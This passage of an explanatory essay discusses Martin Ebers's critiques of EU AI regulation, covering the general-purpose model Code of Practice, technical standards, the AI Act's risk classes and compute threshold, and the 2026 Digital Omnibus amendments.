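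He also objected that the draft contained duties that are not in the Act. It required providers of the most powerful models to have outside evaluators assess systemic risks before release, whereas the Act requires providers to test their models but not to use outside evaluators. Ebers complained that the Code could become a "Trojan horse" for changing the Act without a democratic procedure, though he did not dispute that such requirements might be reasonable.

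Ebers's later criticism that soft law is too powerful is compatible with his 2020 view that it is too weak, since in both cases he wants the legislature to make the important decisions. But the later criticism is open to dispute, because the Act leaves it to the Code to work out what adequate testing involves, and outside evaluation is a plausible answer. Independent oversight is also one of Wagner's conditions for taking an ethical framework seriously. The final Code kept outside evaluation but allowed exceptions, for instance for models similar to one already shown to be safe.

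Ebers may also overstate the legal advantage of following the Code. He wrote that providers that follow an approved Code will have a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume they comply unless they can show otherwise. The Act expressly grants this presumption to companies that follow official European standards, but for codes it provides only that companies may rely on them "to demonstrate compliance".

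*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the opposite worry, finding that industry did much to shape the Code and that the Code gives providers considerable discretion over how to comply. The Code can add a duty in one place and still leave companies too much freedom in another.

### Who writes the technical standards?

The Code was meant to fill the gap until standards were ready. But the Commission has since delayed work on standards for general-purpose models so it can test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

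For high-risk systems, such as the emergency-call software, the EU relies on standards from the start. The Act sets out general requirements, and the Commission asks two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn them into technical specifications, which their joint committee drafts. If the Commission accepts a standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to meet those requirements. Companies may choose another method, but Ebers points out that they usually follow the standard because the alternatives cost more and are harder to administer.

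In 2020 Cantero Gamito and Ebers had already said it was important to examine the values underlying standard-setting. Ebers has since made the subject a focus of his work, and in 2022 he received a five-year grant to research private rule-making and the governance of AI, according to Örebro University's *Martin Ebers*. The concern is now widespread. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Position Paper on European AI Regulation* (2025) warns that relying heavily on standards could shift regulatory power to private actors. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, concerns the transparency of the committee's work and the committee's range of experts.

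The EU Court of Justice has come to treat standards more like ordinary law. In *James Elliott* (2016), it held that standards of this kind form part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that the public must have free access to some of them, in that case standards on toy safety. Neither judgment gives parliaments a say in what the committee writes.

Standards for AI are also hard to write. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) write in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that this is partly because AI systems can behave randomly and depend on their data. In June 2026 the head of ETSI, another European standards body, said that the AI rules would succeed only if they became practical standards, as Preiss and Newman (2026) reported in *ETSI chief eyes larger AI role as EU grapples with standards gap*. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) concludes that both the existing and the planned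 standards on robustness are insufficient, partly because they deal almost exclusively with neural networks.

Even a finished standard may not help the emergency-call company choose a setting. The AI Act will require an "appropriate level of accuracy", which is binding but hardly more precise than the 2019 guidelines. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the Act does not specify what level is appropriate, and that standard-setters usually avoid hard questions of value. One such question is how many false alarms to accept for each cardiac arrest detected. If the standard leaves this open, the company will have to decide alone, as it would have under the guidelines, but an authority can reject its answer and fine it.

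## Which ways of regulating AI does he weigh, and which did the EU choose?

A legislature that opts for binding law still has to decide how much the law should cover, when to pass it and whether to act alone or with other countries. Ebers discusses these choices in about six pages near the end of the chapter. He compares general with sector-specific regulation, sets out questions for assessing the need to regulate, and considers at which level to regulate, from global to regional. He then discusses instruments for modernising existing law and closes by calling for innovation-friendly regulation.

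### One law or many?

Sector-specific regulation sets separate rules for fields such as cars or medical devices, whereas a general law applies to AI in all fields. An image-recognition program may miss a pedestrian when it steers a car, miss a tumour in a hospital or miscount boxes in a warehouse. The authorities for cars and medical devices already know how to test for such failures, and the warehouse hardly needs special rules. But some fields have no such authority. Nobody licenses recruitment software, for example, so purely sector-specific regulation could easily leave it unregulated.

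In the preface, Ebers and Navas summarise Ebers's view that there is no one-size-fits-all solution and that policy makers should assess the need for new rules "for each sector and for every application separately", considering the risks and legal interests involved. Assessing each application matters as much as assessing each sector, since a hospital may use one program to diagnose cancer and another to allocate parking spaces.

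Such an assessment might show, for example, that the rejected job applicant needs access to evidence rather than a second ban on discrimination. Legislators could give her that access by amending anti-discrimination law, without passing a law on AI.

Ebers wants binding rules, but only where someone has identified a specific gap, so he can warn against premature regulation and still hold that soft law will not suffice. The weakness of this approach is that the applicant bears any harm that occurs while evidence of a gap is still missing. Cantero Gamito and Ebers's exception for fundamental rights partly answers this objection, but it is very wide, because software for hiring, lending, welfare and policing nearly always affects such rights.

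Choosing between national and international regulation involves a similar trade-off. A single country can act quickly, and others can learn from its mistakes, but if each country makes its own rules, a manufacturer may face 27 sets of them within the EU alone. A worldwide treaty would avoid this if governments could agree on more than general principles.

Legislators can modernise existing law by amending a statute, as the EU did with product liability, and courts can do it by reinterpreting one, as the EU Court of Justice did with automated decisions. Regulators can also let companies try out products under supervision, in a "regulatory sandbox". Sandboxes suit Ebers's plea because they produce evidence about a product before anyone writes permanent rules for it.

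### Four models from the same year

In *Models of Law and Regulation for AI* (2020), Nicolas Petit and Jerome De Cooman instead sorted the options by the kind of question lawyers ask. In their black-letter model, lawyers ask how existing rules apply to AI, for instance whether software is a product. In the emergent model, they ask whether AI raises problems so new that it needs its own rules, such as legal personality for robots. The ethical model starts from what is morally right. The risk regulation model starts from how likely and serious a harm is, so that the law can reduce it in advance.

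Ebers's advice combines several of these models. He starts with existing law, accepts new rules where it fails, and wants legislators to consider the risks of each application. Petit and De Cooman found weaknesses in all four models and proposed a fifth, which starts from externalities, the harms an activity imposes on other people. The EU chose risk regulation.

### The White Paper's two-step test

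In February 2020 the European Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out plans for legislation and invites comments. It proposed mandatory requirements for high-risk AI and voluntary labels for the rest. An application would normally count as high-risk only if significant risks were likely both in its sector, such as healthcare or transport, and from its particular use. A hospital's appointment system would usually not count, because scheduling appointments is unlikely to create significant risks. Recruitment software and remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, would always count as high-risk.

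Cantero Gamito and Ebers welcomed the White Paper but found its test for high risk vague. Both conditions depended on the word "significant", and a company developing a program to prioritise emergency patients, for example, could not be sure what that word meant. Still, the test was close to what Ebers had recommended, because it looked first at the sector and then at the use. The Commission dropped the test 14 months later, when it proposed the AI Act.

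### How the AI Act classifies risks

The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. It sorts AI systems into four classes.

The Act bans the practices in its top class. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists nine, including harmful manipulation, social scoring, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and the untargeted collection of facial images to build recognition databases.

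A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that EU law already regulates and that needs an outside safety assessment, such as a lift or a surgical robot, or a safety component of such a product. Or its use may be listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including education, employment, essential services, law enforcement and migration. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical documentation, and design the system to allow human oversight and to be accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

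The Act imposes transparency duties on the third class. For example, a chatbot's provider must ensure that people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems, such as spam filters, fall into the lowest class, which has almost no requirements. General-purpose models have separate rules.

The Act departs from Ebers's advice because it is a general law that lists high-risk uses in advance. Companies that sell software for marking exams or assessing asylum applications face the same basic requirements, and neither the company nor an authority first assesses how dangerous the particular product is. The departure is only partial, because Annex III lists particular uses rather than whole sectors, and the Act leaves the detailed requirements for cars, aircraft and ships to the laws on those products.

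### Is the Act really risk-based?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) agrees that risk-based regulation is the right approach but argues that important parts of the EU's AI Act do not follow it. He says such a law should weigh benefits as well as risks, treat technologies with equivalent effects equally, be based on evidence, impose burdens in proportion to risk, and allow corrections when the original assessment proves wrong.

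His best example of a failure to weigh benefits is a hypothetical choice between an opaque program that detects 950 of 1,000 tumours and one that detects 900 but whose reasoning doctors can follow. EU law on medical devices lets a manufacturer argue that the 50 additional detections outweigh the opacity. Ebers finds it unclear whether the AI Act permits the same argument, since it deals with preventing risks and says little about benefits. However, the Act requires only that a system be "sufficiently" transparent for its users to interpret the output. Ebers himself considers that wording flexible, so a sensible authority could probably approve the opaque program.

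Ebers also objects that politics rather than evidence determined what counts as high-risk. The Commission relied heavily on public consultations and conceded that robust evidence of harm from AI was scarce. Parliament and the member states then added further bans and high-risk areas with little or no justification. This criticism is largely fair, but evidence is scarce partly because companies have had few duties to record or report failures. Legislators may therefore have to pass a law before they can get the evidence.

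Ebers argues that the Act regulates too much in some places and too little in others because the list is fixed in advance. A tool that finds duplicate job applications may fall under Annex III only because employers use it in recruitment. Its provider can claim an exception for minor tasks, but must document why it applies. A health app that does not legally count as a medical device may escape nearly all duties, even if it gives patients dangerous advice. Ebers also criticises the exemption for military systems, which covers autonomous weapons.

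Ebers also criticizes the Act's definition of AI. He thinks it covers almost all software, so that predictable programs in high-risk fields face requirements that legislators designed for machine learning. This overstates the definition's reach, because a recital (an introductory paragraph that explains an EU law) excludes software that only executes rules defined solely by people. The definition still covers some predictable systems, but predictable systems can also be harmful. For example, a credit program that always deducts points for a certain postcode is easy to understand but may still discriminate.

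For general-purpose models, the Act uses the amount of computation in training as a sign of danger. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates this amount as

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* the number of word fragments in its training data. With 15 trillion word fragments, a model with 100 billion values needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and stays below the line. One with 120 billion needs about 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it, though it is unlikely to be much more dangerous.

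Ebers points out that smaller models can be just as risky, that risk also depends on how people use a model, and that France and Germany lobbied for a threshold that would spare their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The threshold is therefore a crude measure. But a company can calculate whether a model will cross it before training is complete, while most dangers can't be calculated that early. Crossing the threshold also creates only a presumption, which the provider can contest, and the Commission can designate smaller models.

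Finally, he complains that the Act overlaps with data protection law, medical device law and the EU's machinery regulation, which impose similar duties in different words. For example, the machinery regulation and the AI Act both require human oversight and data recording, but differ in the details. Several authorities may also investigate the same system, and in the worst case each may fine the company.

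### Repairs and a sponsor

Ebers thinks the Commission could repair much of this without a new law. It can publish guidelines on how the requirements apply to different techniques, so that a predictable program needs less oversight than one that keeps learning. It can also adopt delegated acts, which are rules it makes under a power in the statute, subject to a veto by Parliament or the member states. It can use them to change the list of high-risk uses, widen the exceptions and replace the computation threshold. Ebers wants it to base such decisions on evidence and to treat benefits as a separate criterion.

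These repairs have limits. The Commission may remove a use from the list only if this does not lower the overall level of protection, so a large benefit might not be enough to justify removal. Guidelines cannot change the definition of AI or remove a contradiction between two statutes, and Ebers accepts that many of the overlaps can be resolved only by revising sector-specific laws. His reliance on the Commission is also in tension with his later complaint that the Code of Practice could change the Act without a democratic procedure.

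The study had support from CCIA Europe, the European office of a trade association whose members include Google, Amazon and Meta. Ebers acknowledges this at the start and says the views reflect his own expertise. Many of his proposals would reduce the duties of CCIA's members, so readers have reason to check them carefully. But four years earlier he had already recommended judging each sector and application separately, and his complaints about health apps and weapons are arguments for more regulation.

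### The opposite criticism

Other lawyers think the Act requires too little of companies. In *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?* (2025), Nathalie Smuha and Karen Yeung argue that it leaves critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. For most uses on the high-risk list, providers check their own systems for compliance, and only certain biometric systems may need an outside assessment. People can complain to an authority and, after some decisions, demand an explanation, but the Act gives them no right to compensation.

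Ebers also has a deeper objection to the Act's risk-based method. He draws on Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who deny that violations of fundamental rights can simply be ranked from trivial to serious, and he adds that risk analysis tends to accept harm to individuals in exchange for gains to society. For example, a welfare office's program might speed up payments to 100,000 people but wrongly cut off 20. The average risk is tiny, but each of those 20 people may be unable to pay the rent.

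Both sides therefore dislike that the Act treats fundamental rights as a matter of product safety. They disagree mainly about who should bear the burden in doubtful cases. Ebers finds it excessive that the seller of the duplicate-finding tool has to justify an exception. His opponents can reply that a company with an interest in the answer should not decide whether it qualifies. A legislature could partly satisfy both sides by exempting such tools outright and requiring an outside assessment of the welfare program.

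The EU had a legal reason for choosing product safety law. It has no general power to harmonise the protection of human rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the internal market. Ebers concludes that countries without this constraint should not copy the Act. He also doubts that many will, because the Act relies on a large body of other EU law and governments disagree about what a principle such as fairness requires. South Korea has since introduced a general AI law with special duties for "high-impact" systems, but without the EU's list of bans. This suggests that countries may borrow only parts of the European approach.

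### The Digital Omnibus

The EU revised the Act before most of its high-risk rules had begun to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the result, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules would have started to apply six days later. The regulation gives late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the dates that now apply:

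| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
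| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

Many systems will have even longer to comply. If a company starts selling a recruitment program in November 2027, it may generally keep selling it without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Since companies update software often, the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to launch early and postpone improvements. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline.

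Besides changing the dates, the Omnibus moves partway towards the sectoral regulation that Ebers recommended. Most of the Act will no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The park-sweeping robot would then have to meet one set of safety rules. An online commentary, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, which will be true if the Commission finishes on time.

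Medical devices remain under both laws, but the European Parliament and Council authorised the Commission to lift individual requirements of the AI Act where product law already provides equivalent protection. They also narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude software that only makes a product faster or more convenient. This removes some needless burdens, although the distinction may be hard to draw. In the park robot, for example, a time-saving function became a danger to people.

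The provider of the duplicate-finding tool gets a smaller concession. It must still document why the tool is not high-risk and enter it in an EU database, but the entry requires less information. The Omnibus also centralises some supervision by having the Commission's AI Office oversee many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which should reduce the risk of parallel investigations.

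The Omnibus made the Act stricter in one respect by adding a ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It applies to apps designed for this purpose, and to general image generators if such images are foreseeable and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The Commission could not have added the ban by a delegated act, so the legislature had to amend the statute.

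The amendments keep the broad definition of AI and the list of high-risk uses, and do not make benefits a separate criterion. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU has only gained time. She holds that the Act still over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that digital-rights groups thought the EU's wider deregulation programme, which also covers data protection, went too far, while industry found it too slow.
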